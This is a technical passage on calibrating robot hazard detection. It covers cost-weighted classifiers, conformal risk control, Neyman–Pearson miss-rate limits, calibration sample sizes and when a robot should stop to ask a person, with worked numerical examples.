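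*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) tested weighting on a simulated wheeled robot crossing a 20-metre square arena with eight round obstacles. The system had no VLM. A classifier received 21 measurements from the previous second, such as speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, and predicted whether a failure would occur in the next five seconds. The simulator added sensor noise, sensor dropouts and steering drift in some of the 2,000 runs.

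Ferzana set the cost of a failure at 1 if the robot strayed more than three metres from its direct route, 5 if it came within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, and 25 if it collided. Each training example had a weight of 1 plus twice its cost, so a near miss counted 11 times as much as a harmless example. A second version raised the weight further when the robot was moving fast, its sensors were unreliable or an obstacle was close.

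The table shows the results for logistic regression, the simplest of the four classifiers. High-severity recall is the share of near misses and collisions that the classifier predicted.

| Method | High-severity recall | Spurious rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity ignored | 0.851 | 0.143 | 1,940 |
| Threshold moved | 0.918 | 0.237 | 1,044 |
| Fixed weights | 0.985 | 0.333 | 313 |
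| Adaptive weights | 0.998 | 0.499 | 82 |

Every gain in recall came with more false alarms, so the table alone can't show whether weighting improved the classifier or only made it flag more cases. Ferzana therefore used separate simulation runs to choose a threshold for each weighted version, so that both raised false alarms in about 33% of harmless cases. Recall was then 0.986 with adaptive weights and 0.984 with fixed ones. Nearly all of the adaptive version's advantage had come from flagging more cases, which an engineer could also have achieved by lowering the fixed version's threshold.

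The matched comparison did not include the classifier that ignored severity, so it cannot be used to check the larger jump from 0.851 to 0.985. Other results suggest that caution explains much of that jump as well. With fixed weights, the probability that the classifier scored a random failure above a random harmless case fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.934. Weighting did change which failures the classifier caught. Recall for near misses was lower than recall for all failures before weighting and higher afterwards.

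A better classifier helped more than any weighting. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached a high-severity recall of 0.998 with severity ignored. Its precision of 0.982 works out to a spurious rate of about 1.4%. Logistic regression reached the same recall only at a spurious rate of 50%.

The experiment also shows how many false alarms it can take to avoid the last few misses. In each test round, switching from fixed to adaptive weights avoided missed failures equivalent to about 46 near misses but added about 1,000 false alarms, or 22 for each near-miss equivalent. Ferzana had discarded about eight in nine harmless cases before training and testing, so at the simulator's natural frequencies the figure would be about 195.

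The main simulation produced no collisions, so the cost of 25 had no effect on these results. Ferzana ran another 600 simulations with weaker obstacle avoidance, and 108 of them ended in a collision. With fixed weights, recall for collisions rose from 0.850 to 0.966 and the spurious rate rose from 0.235 to 0.413. With adaptive weights, recall reached 0.984 and the spurious rate reached 0.799. Ferzana considers fixed weights more practical for most robots.

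In a test on recordings from a real wall-following robot, high-severity recall rose from 0.679 to 1.000. The "severe" events were sharp right turns that the robot had completed successfully, so the result is weak evidence about hazard detection.

### Weighting severity in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how often the robot will miss a hazard, which a threshold or a training weight does not. It produces a prediction set, which contains the answers a model cannot rule out at a chosen confidence level. For each example in the calibration set, the engineer computes a nonconformity score, which is high when the true answer fits the model's output badly. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. For 90% confidence, the engineer picks a cut-off that about 90% of the scores fall below. On a new image, the prediction set contains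 every answer whose score is below the cut-off.

The basic method counts every omitted answer equally. If 5% of cases are hazards, the sets could leave out all of them and still contain the truth 95% of the time. Singh and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets with a rare, costly class, such as fraud or equipment failure. When the rare class was the true answer, the sets contained it less than 1% of the time in the worst cases. Separate cut-offs for each class raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points. But separate cut-offs for "hazard" and "no hazard" still treat a missed laptop and a missed child as equally serious.

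*Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes severity into account. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It divides the risk of a decision into non-coverage risk, the harm that follows when the set omits the true answer, and ambiguity risk, the cost of a set with too many answers to be useful.
2. It weights the nonconformity scores by risk, so that the consequences of leaving an answer out affect which answers stay in the set.
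3. It calibrates the sets to keep non-coverage risk below a chosen limit, while trying to reduce ambiguity.

CNCRC has two versions, one that favours robustness and one that favours smaller sets. It met strict risk limits in adversarial tests and outperformed every method it was compared with on a large clinical benchmark. A clinical classifier scores a fixed list of diagnoses, but a robot's VLM may never name the wet floor as a possible hazard, in which case there is no score to weight.

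*CHOIR* (2026), which predicts how badly people are hurt in road crashes, includes a severity-weighted limit that is easier to follow in numbers. It uses conformal risk control, a method that limits an average loss instead of the frequency of errors:

1. Give each severity a cost, and divide by the largest so that all costs lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each calibration example, record the cost of the true severity if the prediction set omits it, and zero if the set includes it.
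3. Average these losses at each available setting, from the least cautious to the most.
4. Choose the least cautious setting that satisfies the formula below, where n is the number of calibration examples.

(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The second term allows for the next case being the worst possible. Suppose an engineer applies this to a robot, with FMCSA's severity fractions as costs and a limit of 0.001. That limit permits at most one omitted death in 1,000 cases, one omitted moderate injury in 47, or one omitted minor injury in three. With fewer than 999 calibration examples, the second term alone exceeds the limit, so no setting passes and the robot has to use the most cautious one.

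The guarantee covers the average cost, so a robot could meet it while omitting many small injuries. It also applies to injuries as recorded. *CHOIR* needs a further assumption to cover crashes in which the official report understates the injury, and a robot operator whose staff don't report minor scalds would have the same problem.

Severe injuries are usually the rarest, so the outcomes with the highest weights have the fewest examples. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) analyses this problem in a method that lets users choose how much weight each class gets. The less data a heavily weighted class has, the larger the prediction sets become. The paper's remedy is to reduce the weight of such a class after counting its examples. That may be acceptable for identifying plants, but for a robot it would mean giving less weight to fatal accidents because few have happened.

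### Updating the safety margin after each violation

A method calibrated in advance can fail when conditions change, so adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts its margin while the system runs. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) modifies ACI to react more strongly to severe violations.

Their method uses a function h of the same kind as CORE's, positive inside the safe area and negative outside. At each step:

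1. A model predicts what h will be after each possible command, and the controller accepts only commands for which the prediction is at least as large as a safety margin.
2. After the move, the software measures the actual h and calculates how wrong the prediction was.
3. It assigns a loss L. If the error was within the margin, L is 0. If the error exceeded the margin but the system stayed safe, L is 1. If the system also left the safe area, L is 1 + β × severity, where severity runs from 0 to 1 and β controls how much it matters.
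4. It updates a number δ and sets the new margin just wide enough to cover a share 1 − δ of recent errors.

The update is:

new δ = old δ + γ × (target − L)

One of the paper's tests simulated a car in a valley, with a step size γ of 0.01, a target of 0.1 and a β of 100. With these values, each accurate prediction raises δ by 0.001, which slightly narrows the margin. An error without a violation lowers δ by 0.009. A violation with a severity of 0.05 lowers it by 0.059, so a δ of 0.1 falls to 0.041 and the margin covers about 96% of recent errors instead of 90%. It takes 59 accurate predictions to undo that change. Standard ACI, which sets β to zero, would lower δ by only 0.009 after the violation, the same as after any other error.

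Wu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of steps spent in violation is at most the target, and the average severity is at most the target divided by β, which is 0.001 in this test. They compared their cost-aware method with standard ACI on four simulated control problems, each designed so that better performance pushes the system towards danger. The cost-aware method had fewer and less severe violations on all four, with slightly worse task performance. The table gives single runs of the car problem.

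| Method and target | Steps in violation | Average severity over all steps | Task cost, in thousandths (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACI, 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI, 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard ACI, 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware ACI, 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

The cost-aware version is clearly safer than standard ACI when both have the same target. But standard ACI with a target of 0.01 does better than the cost-aware version with a target of 0.1 on all three measures, including task performance. As in Ferzana's experiment, much of the apparent improvement comes from a more cautious setting. The paper's analysis supports this, since the long-run error rate settles at target / (1 + β × average severity of an error). Standard ACI with a lower target would reach the same rate.

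With the cost-aware version, the engineer doesn't have to guess the lower target in advance, because the margin widens automatically when conditions get worse. In another simulation, with both targets at 0.5, the cost-aware system recovered after one violation, while standard ACI had ten in the same period.

A robot with a VLM would get less protection than these results suggest. The method can respond only to violations it can measure. If the VLM overlooks a wet floor, the robot can cross it every day without registering a violation. Even for known hazards, the margin widens only after a prediction has failed, which may be after somebody is hurt. The proofs also assume that a safe command, such as emergency braking, always exists, but a two-legged robot may not have one.

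### Applying the costs to a finished prediction set

An engineer can also leave the prediction sets alone and use the costs only when choosing an action. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a rule for this. For each action, the robot finds the worst loss among the answers in the set and the worst loss among those outside it. If the second is larger, it adds the difference, multiplied by the set's permitted error rate:

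worst-case expected loss = worst loss inside + error rate × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The robot takes the action with the lowest result. Suppose the set contains only "no hazard" and the permitted error rate is 1%. If the robot goes ahead, the worst loss inside the set is 0 and the worst loss outside is R, so the result is 0.01 × R. If it constrains, the result is 1. The robot should therefore constrain whenever R is above 100, even though the set excludes the hazard at 99% confidence.

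This rule requires only a set whose overall error rate is known, not an accurate probability for each image. For water over a laptop, with R at 70, an error rate of 1% is low enough to let the arm go ahead. For coffee over a child, the error rate would have to be below about one in 9,350.

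## Setting a limit on misses and showing that it is met

An operator who can't put a price on an injury can instead set the tolerated miss rate (α) and then choose the threshold that causes the fewest spurious constraints while keeping the miss rate at or below α. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) recommend it whenever one error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, is much worse than the other.

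Applied to the five-band example, the approach gives these settings:

| Limit α | Robot constrains | Missed hazards a day | Spurious constraints a day | Implied cost ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Bands 1–2 | 8 | 50 | 3 to 20 |
| 10% | Bands 1–3 | 3 | 150 | 20 to 100 |
| 2% | Bands 1–4 | 1 | 350 | 100 to 600 |
| 1% | All bands | 0 | 950 | Over 600 |

The last column shows how many spurious constraints are added for each miss avoided as the limit tightens. Cutting the miss rate from 6% to 2% adds 100 per miss avoided, so a 2% limit is too strict for water over a laptop, where R was about 70, and too lax for coffee over a child.

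The cost ratio implied by a limit also varies from building to building. If a quieter hospital had half as many hazards in every band and the same number of harmless cases, the same cut would add 200 spurious constraints per miss avoided. As hazards get rarer, a fixed limit therefore requires more spurious constraints per miss avoided, while a fixed cost ratio lets the miss rate rise. An operator should work out the implied ratio before committing to a limit.

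The case for a limit is partly practical. According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with a rare class, cost-based learning requires known costs and doesn't explicitly hold the worse error below a chosen level. A limit does, and people who disagree about the cost of a scald may still agree to limit misses to 2%. But the pure Neyman–Pearson approach gives no credit for reducing misses further once the limit is met. With α at 10% and R at 200, it constrains only bands 1–3, although constraining band 4 as well would lower the total cost. The combination suggested earlier avoids this mistake by using α as a ceiling and costs to decide how far below it to go.

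### Counting misses on a calibration set

A threshold that missed 2% of the hazards in a test may miss more than 2% in use, because the test hazards were only a sample. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and, for each set, chose the least restrictive threshold with a measured error of at most 5%. Only about half of those thresholds had a true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

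Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule with a built-in margin. It is the method that *CHOIR* used with severity costs, and for plain misses it only requires counting:

1. Collect n real hazards, labelled by people and kept out of training.
2. Run the VLM on each one and record its hazard score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the hazards that score below it. These are the misses, k.
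4. Take the least restrictive threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.
5. If no threshold passes, constrain everything.

With 500 hazards and an α of 2%, (k + 1)/501 must be at most 0.02, so k can be at most 9. The engineer sorts the 500 scores and puts the threshold at the tenth lowest, which leaves nine hazards below it. A threshold that misses ten hazards is too high, even though ten is exactly 2% of 500, because 11/501 is about 2.2%.

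The extra 1 stands for the next hazard the robot meets. If that hazard is like the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The robot misses the hazard only if the score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/501, just under 2%.

A test must include enough hazards even if none are missed. When k = 0, the rule becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 hazards, and with fewer the robot has to constrain everything.

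Labellers have to look at both the scenes the VLM flagged and those it did not. Otherwise the calibration set will leave out the hazards that the VLM misses. At a prevalence of 5%, finding 99 hazards means labelling about 2,000 judgments, or two days of work for the robot in the five-band example.

### Average limits and confident ones

The 2% in this example is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so a particular set can give a higher miss rate. With 500 hazards and nine permitted misses, the rule produces a threshold with a true miss rate above 2% about 46% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show the same kind of spread in a test on images of gut polyps, where the miss rate is the share of the polyp that the software fails to mark. They set a limit of 10% and repeated the calibration 1,000 times. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard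 deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many runs exceeded 10%.

An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that the one threshold the robot will use meets the limit α can permit fewer misses, choosing a number so low that a system with a true miss rate of α would miss that many or fewer at most 5% of the time. For 500 hazards and a limit of 2%, this allows four misses instead of nine.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, give the smallest calibration set that can work, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong:

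n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a limit of 1% and a δ of 5%, the result is 298.1, so the engineer needs 299 hazards and the threshold must catch all of them.

| Limit α | Hazards needed, on average | Hazards needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With only these minimum numbers of examples, the hazard with the lowest score sets the threshold, so one odd example can make the robot stop for almost everything. More examples allow a few misses and a less restrictive threshold.

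The average limit may be enough for someone who will meet few hazards. It protects a manufacturer that copies one threshold to 1,000 robots less well, because if the calibration set happened to be unrepresentative, all 1,000 robots will miss too many hazards. The manufacturer can also afford the larger calibration set more easily.

The published tests of robots with VLMs are small by this standard. CORE missed two of 15 unsafe runs on the real robot, so its true miss rate could be as high as 36%, at 95% confidence.

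### Why harmless cases must stay out of the count

If the engineer calibrates on all cases together, the limit applies to both kinds of error combined, and most cases are harmless. If 5% of cases are hazardous, a system that never flags anything makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, which gives (50 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 5.1%. It would miss every hazard and still pass any limit of 5.1% or more.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured this effect on four sets of chemical compounds. They built prediction sets that should contain the right label 90% of the time, first with one cut-off for all compounds and then with a separate cut-off for each class.

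| Property predicted | Share of compounds in the rare class | Rare class covered, one cut-off | Rare class covered, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Triggering a stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

On the blood–brain barrier data, the single cut-off covered 90.2% of all compounds, so the overall figure gave no hint of a problem. The paper explains the pattern with a short identity. If overall coverage is on target, then:

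shortfall in the rare class = surplus in the common class × (share of common class / share of rare class)

At a hazard prevalence of 5%, the ratio of harmless cases to hazards is 95/5, or 19. Each extra percentage point of coverage on harmless cases can then offset a 19-point shortfall on hazards in the overall coverage. This identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any pair of classes, not only for the molecules.

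With separate cut-offs, the average prediction set in the clinical-trial data grew from about one label to 1.75, so most sets contained both answers. For a robot, this would mean more spurious constraints.

Harmless cases don't affect the count of misses, so calibrating on hazards alone also keeps the limit valid if hazards become more or less common, provided that the hazards themselves look the same. An engineer can therefore collect hazards on purpose, for example by putting out wet floor signs, without correcting for their frequency.

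### Warning systems and robot arms

Before VLMs were common in robotics, Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied hazard-only calibration to robot warning systems (*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, 2021). One of their systems predicted the paths of nearby cars and warned the driver if another car was likely to come too close. They calibrated it on 50 to 70 dangerous situations from a public driving data set. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

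In a harder test, the system had to warn when a robot gripper's grasp would fail. With the limit on misses set at 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11% of the good grasps. With the limit at 10%, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%.

The researchers then replaced the gripper's score with random numbers. The system still met its limit on misses, but only because it gave false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps. A certified miss rate is no evidence that the VLM is any good, so an operator should also ask for the spurious rate at the same threshold.

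Too little data can cause false alarms, just as a bad score can. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system that relies only on the ranking of its scores must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1) × α, where n is the number of dangerous examples and α is the limit on the miss rate. With ten dangerous examples and a limit of 5%, the false alarm rate is at least 45%, however good the model.

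In their paper, a confident guarantee requires many more hazards than in the table above, and the number grows in proportion to 1/α² instead of 1/α. For a limit of 1%, the general-purpose inequality they use requires about 15,000 hazards even if the system catches them all. The exact calculation requires only 299, so engineers have less reason to settle for an average limit than the paper suggests.

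Later work applied the method to hazards that are hard to define in advance. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated flights of a small drone and stops each one when it looks unsafe. The software stores the final state of every stopped flight and raises an alarm when a new flight gets too close to one of those states. In one demonstration, 52% of the original flights hit obstacles that the drone's controller did not know about. With 25 unsafe examples and a 20% limit on misses, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision.

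*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a poor sensor affects a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the safety system had to prevent spills. One version of the system had only a camera, which can't show whether the bottle is full. Another also had a touch sensor in the gripper. Both were calibrated on 50 spills with a 12% limit on misses.

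| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

With 50 trials per cell, 14% is compatible with the 12% limit. Both versions were about equally safe, but the camera-only robot stopped 82% of the harmless pours, compared with 40% for the robot that also had touch. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a low spill probability to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Calibration reduced those misses but caused more needless stops, and only adding touch reduced both.

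### When the guarantee fails

The rule assumes that the calibration hazards and the next hazard are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to appear in any order. Random samples from the same building satisfy this assumption, but photographs from one hospital do not if the robot works in another.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, took three families of models that match an image to one of 1,000 written labels, calibrated them on photographs with a target of 90% coverage, and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. Overall coverage fell only to about 86%, but 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had zero coverage. With 50 images per class, coverage below 70% almost never happens by chance.

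Separate cut-offs for each class, which had worked for the chemical compounds, raised coverage of the worst class of photographs from about 20% to more than 50% but left it at zero for sketches. The cut-offs that suited the photographs had little relation to those that would have suited the sketches. The researchers also could not predict which classes would fail from the models' accuracy or confidence on photographs.

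Larger models did not solve the problem either. The most accurate model was right on 73% of sketches and still left 11% of classes below 70% coverage. Raising the target to 99.9% increased coverage of one model's worst class to only 31%, with prediction sets that contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels. New cut-offs based on labelled sketches lifted coverage of the worst class to 75%. With 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in all, it was about 53%.

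The study used everyday objects rather than hazards, and it measured coverage rather than injuries. Its models also chose from a fixed list, unlike a robot's VLM. Even so, the results are a strong reason to calibrate with images from the place where the robot will work and to count misses separately for each kind of hazard. A single limit for all hazards can hide a kind that the robot always misses. If nine of the 500 calibration hazards are frayed cables, the robot can miss every one and still meet a limit of 2%.

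Unfamiliar hazards can raise the miss rate well above the calibrated limit. If one in ten hazards in deployment is of a new kind that the VLM never flags, a robot calibrated to miss 2% will miss 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a general bound for changed conditions, but it adds up the difference from deployment conditions for every calibration example. With 500 examples, a difference of 0.2% in each adds up to 100%, so the bound permits any miss rate. Their correction for changes that the engineer can measure is more useful. If dark corridors are twice as common in deployment as in the calibration set, each calibration hazard from a dark corridor counts double.

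Repeated looks at the same hazard cause another failure. Misses tend to repeat from frame to frame, so fifty video frames of each of ten wet floors do not count as 500 independent hazards. The driving study took one path at random from each scene for this reason, and the drone study kept one state from each unsafe flight. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) sets the margins of a safety filter around moving people. Each position depends on the previous ones, so the paper uses a version of the method that reweights the data.

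Their guarantee applies to each time step, so it is weaker than it may appear. A robot with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 steps. An operator should state the limit per encounter with a hazard, or per task, and calibrate in the same units.

The rule also requires that a stricter threshold never increases misses, and that the strictest setting prevents them all. A threshold on a single score always meets the first requirement. A set of alternative prompts may not, since a prompt that makes the VLM flag cables more readily could also make it omit the wet floor. The second requirement fails when the VLM leaves a hazard off its list, because that hazard has no score. If the VLM omits 15 of 500 calibration hazards, k can't fall below 15 and no threshold meets a limit of 2%. Even constraining everything on the list would miss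 those 15, so the robot would have to treat the whole area as off-limits.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the component that the engineer calibrated. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) builds a filter that keeps a robot arm away from any situation resembling a picture supplied by the user. It calibrates the measure of resemblance on pairs of matching failures, but the filter acts on a different number, a learned estimate of how close the arm will come to failure. The paper states that the guarantee does not cover this estimate. CORE has a similar gap. If an engineer calibrated its VLM's answers, a hazard would count as caught even if grounding then put the constraint in the wrong place. To cover the whole chain, the engineer has to count a miss whenever the robot enters a dangerous area, whatever the cause.

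All these failures show up as more misses in deployment than α allows. The robot can't report its own misses, so people have to keep labelling a random sample of its judgments, including those where it reported no hazard. Among 200 new hazards, a system that just meets a 2% limit misses four on average and nine or more only about 2% of the time, so nine misses would be a good reason to stop the robot and recalibrate. At a prevalence of 5%, people would have to label about 4,000 judgments to find 200 hazards.

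### Separate limits by severity

If a single miss-rate limit covers all hazards, a robot can make up for failing to detect children by detecting more laptops. The severity-weighted methods described earlier reduce this trading between severe and minor hazards, and separate limits for each type of hazard prevent it.

Wang and colleagues developed such a method to sort 864 COVID-19 patients into severe, moderate and healthy. Each of the two sick groups has its own limit on how often the classifier may place a patient in a less serious group. For a robot, the groups might be hazards that can injure someone, hazards that can only damage property, and harmless cases. The method then works in order:

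1. It sets the threshold for injury hazards, using only examples of injury hazards, so that the robot treats few of them as anything less serious.
2. It sets the threshold for property hazards, using only examples of those, and takes account of the ones that the first threshold has already caught.
3. Among the thresholds that meet both limits, it chooses the combination with the fewest remaining errors.

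The limits hold with a confidence that the user chooses for each group, and *HNPclassifier* (2026) provides the method as a free package for the statistical language R. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a simpler option for a system with only one threshold. The user calculates the threshold each limit requires and applies the strictest, so the robot would be as cautious about laptops as about children.

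Each limit needs its own data. At 95% confidence, a limit of 0.1% for hazards that can kill requires at least 2,995 examples of such hazards, while a limit of 10% for property damage requires at least 29. The rarest hazards therefore need the most examples. Staged scenes, such as a doll under a robot arm, can supply some of them, but only if the VLM scores dolls as it would score children. Adding limits also lowers the confidence that all of them hold. If three limits each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 85%.

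### From a harm target to a miss rate

So far α has been a given. An operator can derive it from the number of injuries that would be acceptable, a target that somebody else may have to set:

injuries a year = hazards a year × α × injuries per miss

Feldman and colleagues use the same reasoning for their drone. The share of flights that crash without warning is at most the miss rate times the share that would crash anyway. To keep unwarned crashes below 2% of flights when 52% would crash, the miss rate must be at most 3.8%. This is also the lowest limit that 25 examples can support.

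The robot in the five-band example meets 50 hazards a day, or 18,250 a year. At an α of 2%, it misses 365 of them. If one miss in 1,000 injures somebody, the robot causes 0.365 injuries a year, or one every two years and nine months. A hospital with 20 such robots would have about seven injuries a year.

Now suppose the target is 0.001 injuries a year for each robot, or one in 1,000 years. Then α must be:

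0.001 / (18,250 × 0.001) = 0.000055

This is one miss a year. To support it even on average, the engineer needs more than 18,000 hazards without a miss, as many as the robot meets in a year. For 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 54,700, or three years' worth. A fleet could collect them faster, but 100 robots working for a few days would not encounter wet winter floors or holiday visitors.

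Even with enough data, the robot would probably constrain nearly everything, because VLMs missed several per cent of hazards or more in the tests described so far, and the threshold for such a limit would have to lie below the lowest score among 18,000 hazards. The figure of one injury per 1,000 misses is also a guess. If the true figure were one in 100, α would have to be ten times lower still.

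Other protections therefore have to provide most of the risk reduction needed to meet the target. If the VLM is held to 2%, it still misses 365 hazards a year, and only one miss in 365,000 can be allowed to lead to an injury, instead of one in 1,000. The other protections must therefore stop all but one in 365 of the accidents that would follow a miss. If the injuries are scalds, the operator could put a lid on the cup and add a laser scanner that slows the arm near people. Two protections that each fail one time in 20 would together fail one time in 400, which is just enough.

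This division reduces the number of successful tests needed from 54,700 to 267. At 95% confidence for each part, the VLM must detect 149 hazards without a miss, and the lid and the scanner must each complete 59 trials without a failure.

The saving depends on the protections failing independently of the VLM and of each other. If the scanner failed in half of the cases that the VLM missed, perhaps because a table edge hid the child from both, the scanner and the lid would both fail in one in 40 of those cases. The expected harm would then be about 0.009 injuries a year, nine times the target. Fifty-nine trials with a child-sized dummy in plain view would not reveal this, so the engineer has to test the scanner in scenes that the VLM has missed.

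## Deciding whether to proceed, constrain or ask

A person can act as one of these other protections. When the VLM's score leaves it unclear whether a hazard is real, the robot can stop and ask somebody nearby or a remote operator. Asking is one of two forms of abstention, which means declining to decide alone, and the other is refusing the task. A question takes up somebody's time, so the robot needs a rule for when an answer is worth that time.

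### Two thresholds instead of one

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out the basic rule for when a pattern-recognition machine should reject a case and leave it for someone else to decide. The machine rejects the case when its most likely answer is not likely enough. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the problem, which assigns penalties to both errors and rejections.

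For a robot, going ahead still costs p × R on average and constraining costs 1 − p, where p is the probability of a hazard. Let a question cost h times as much as a spurious constraint, and suppose for now that the person always answers correctly. Asking is then cheaper than going ahead when p is above h/R, and cheaper than constraining when p is below 1 − h. The rule is therefore:

ask if h/R < p < 1 − h

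Below that range the robot goes ahead, and above it the safety filter imposes a constraint. When R = 1 and h = 0.2, the robot asks if p is between 20% and 80%. Raising R to 50 reduces the lower threshold to 0.4% and leaves the upper one at 80%, so most of the extra questions are about objects that are probably harmless. If h is R/(1 + R) or more, the range is empty and the robot should never ask.

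The table applies the rule to the five-band example, with R = 50 and 1,000 judgments a day.

| Cost of a question | Robot constrains | Robot asks about | Questions | Missed hazards | Spurious constraints | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking not possible | Bands 1–3 | Nothing | 0 | 3 | 150 | 300 |
| 0.6 | Band 1 | Bands 2–3 | 157 | 3 | 10 | 254.2 |
| 0.2 | Nothing | Bands 1–4 | 399 | 1 | 0 | 129.8 |
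| 0.05 | Nothing | All bands | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

At h = 0.2, the questions cost 79.8 and the one remaining miss costs 50. At h = 0.6, the robot misses as many hazards as it would without asking, and the whole saving comes from avoiding 140 spurious constraints. At h = 0.05, the robot asks about everything, so the VLM contributes nothing.

Like a single threshold, the asking range depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a robot, that would mean finding each end of the asking range separately by experiment. This is harder at the lower end, where the calibration set contains few hazards.

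*CATWAY* (2026) applies a three-way rule to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Its costs work out at 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about one that was clear and safe. If every instruction is either unsafe or clear and safe, the robot asks once the chance that the instruction is unsafe reaches one in 19, or about 5%. Ties go to asking.

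### When the person overlooks the hazard

Suppose people overlook 5% of the hazards the robot asks them about. At h = 0.2 the robot asks about 49 hazards a day, so people wrongly clear 2.45 of them on average. Those misses add 122.5 to the total cost, raising it from 129.8 to about 252, which removes most of the benefit of asking.

The robot can recover some of that benefit by asking about different cases. If people overlook a share e of hazards, a question costs h + p × e × R on average, and the rule becomes:

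ask if h / (R × (1 − e)) < p < (1 − h) / (1 + e × R)

With e at 5%, the upper threshold falls from 80% to 23%, while the lower one barely changes. The robot should now constrain bands 1 and 2 without asking. It asks 307 questions about bands 3 and 4, and the total cost falls to about 179. Most of that reduction comes from band 1. Three-quarters of its cases are hazards, so a mistaken all-clear there does far more damage than the ten spurious constraints that questions would avoid.

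The formula assumes that people overlook hazards equally often in every band. A remote operator who sees only the robot's camera image will probably miss a larger share of the hazards that the VLM scored low, since whatever hid them from the VLM may also hide them from the operator.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes wrong answers in a similar calculation, for a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The paper's figures imply that the person gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time, and an answer that leaves the robot with its own diagnosis 15% of the time. If p is now the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

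- acting: 11 − 10p
- asking: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should ask when p is below 59%. That threshold rises to 82% if the question cost is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. At a question cost of 10, the robot should never ask. A help rate measured at one question cost therefore does not show how often the robot should ask at another.

### What a question costs

In the example of water over a laptop, a spurious constraint costs 14.5 cents. Suppose a person's time is worth $30 an hour, or 0.83 cents a second, and the waiting arm's time is worth half a cent a second, as in the earlier detour. A question then costs about 1.33 cents a second, so h = 0.2 corresponds to a question lasting about two seconds and h = 0.6 to one lasting six and a half. If a question takes more than about 11 seconds, the arm should never ask, because a detour costs less.

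When coffee and medicine share a tray, by contrast, a spurious constraint costs about $33.50 on average and a miss about $1,356. A question that takes a full minute costs 80 cents, so h is only 0.024, and the robot should ask whenever the chance of a hazard is between about 0.06% and 98%. This holds only if waiting a minute does not harm the patient. Asking is most valuable when both errors are expensive, and is often unnecessary when the robot can take a cheap detour.

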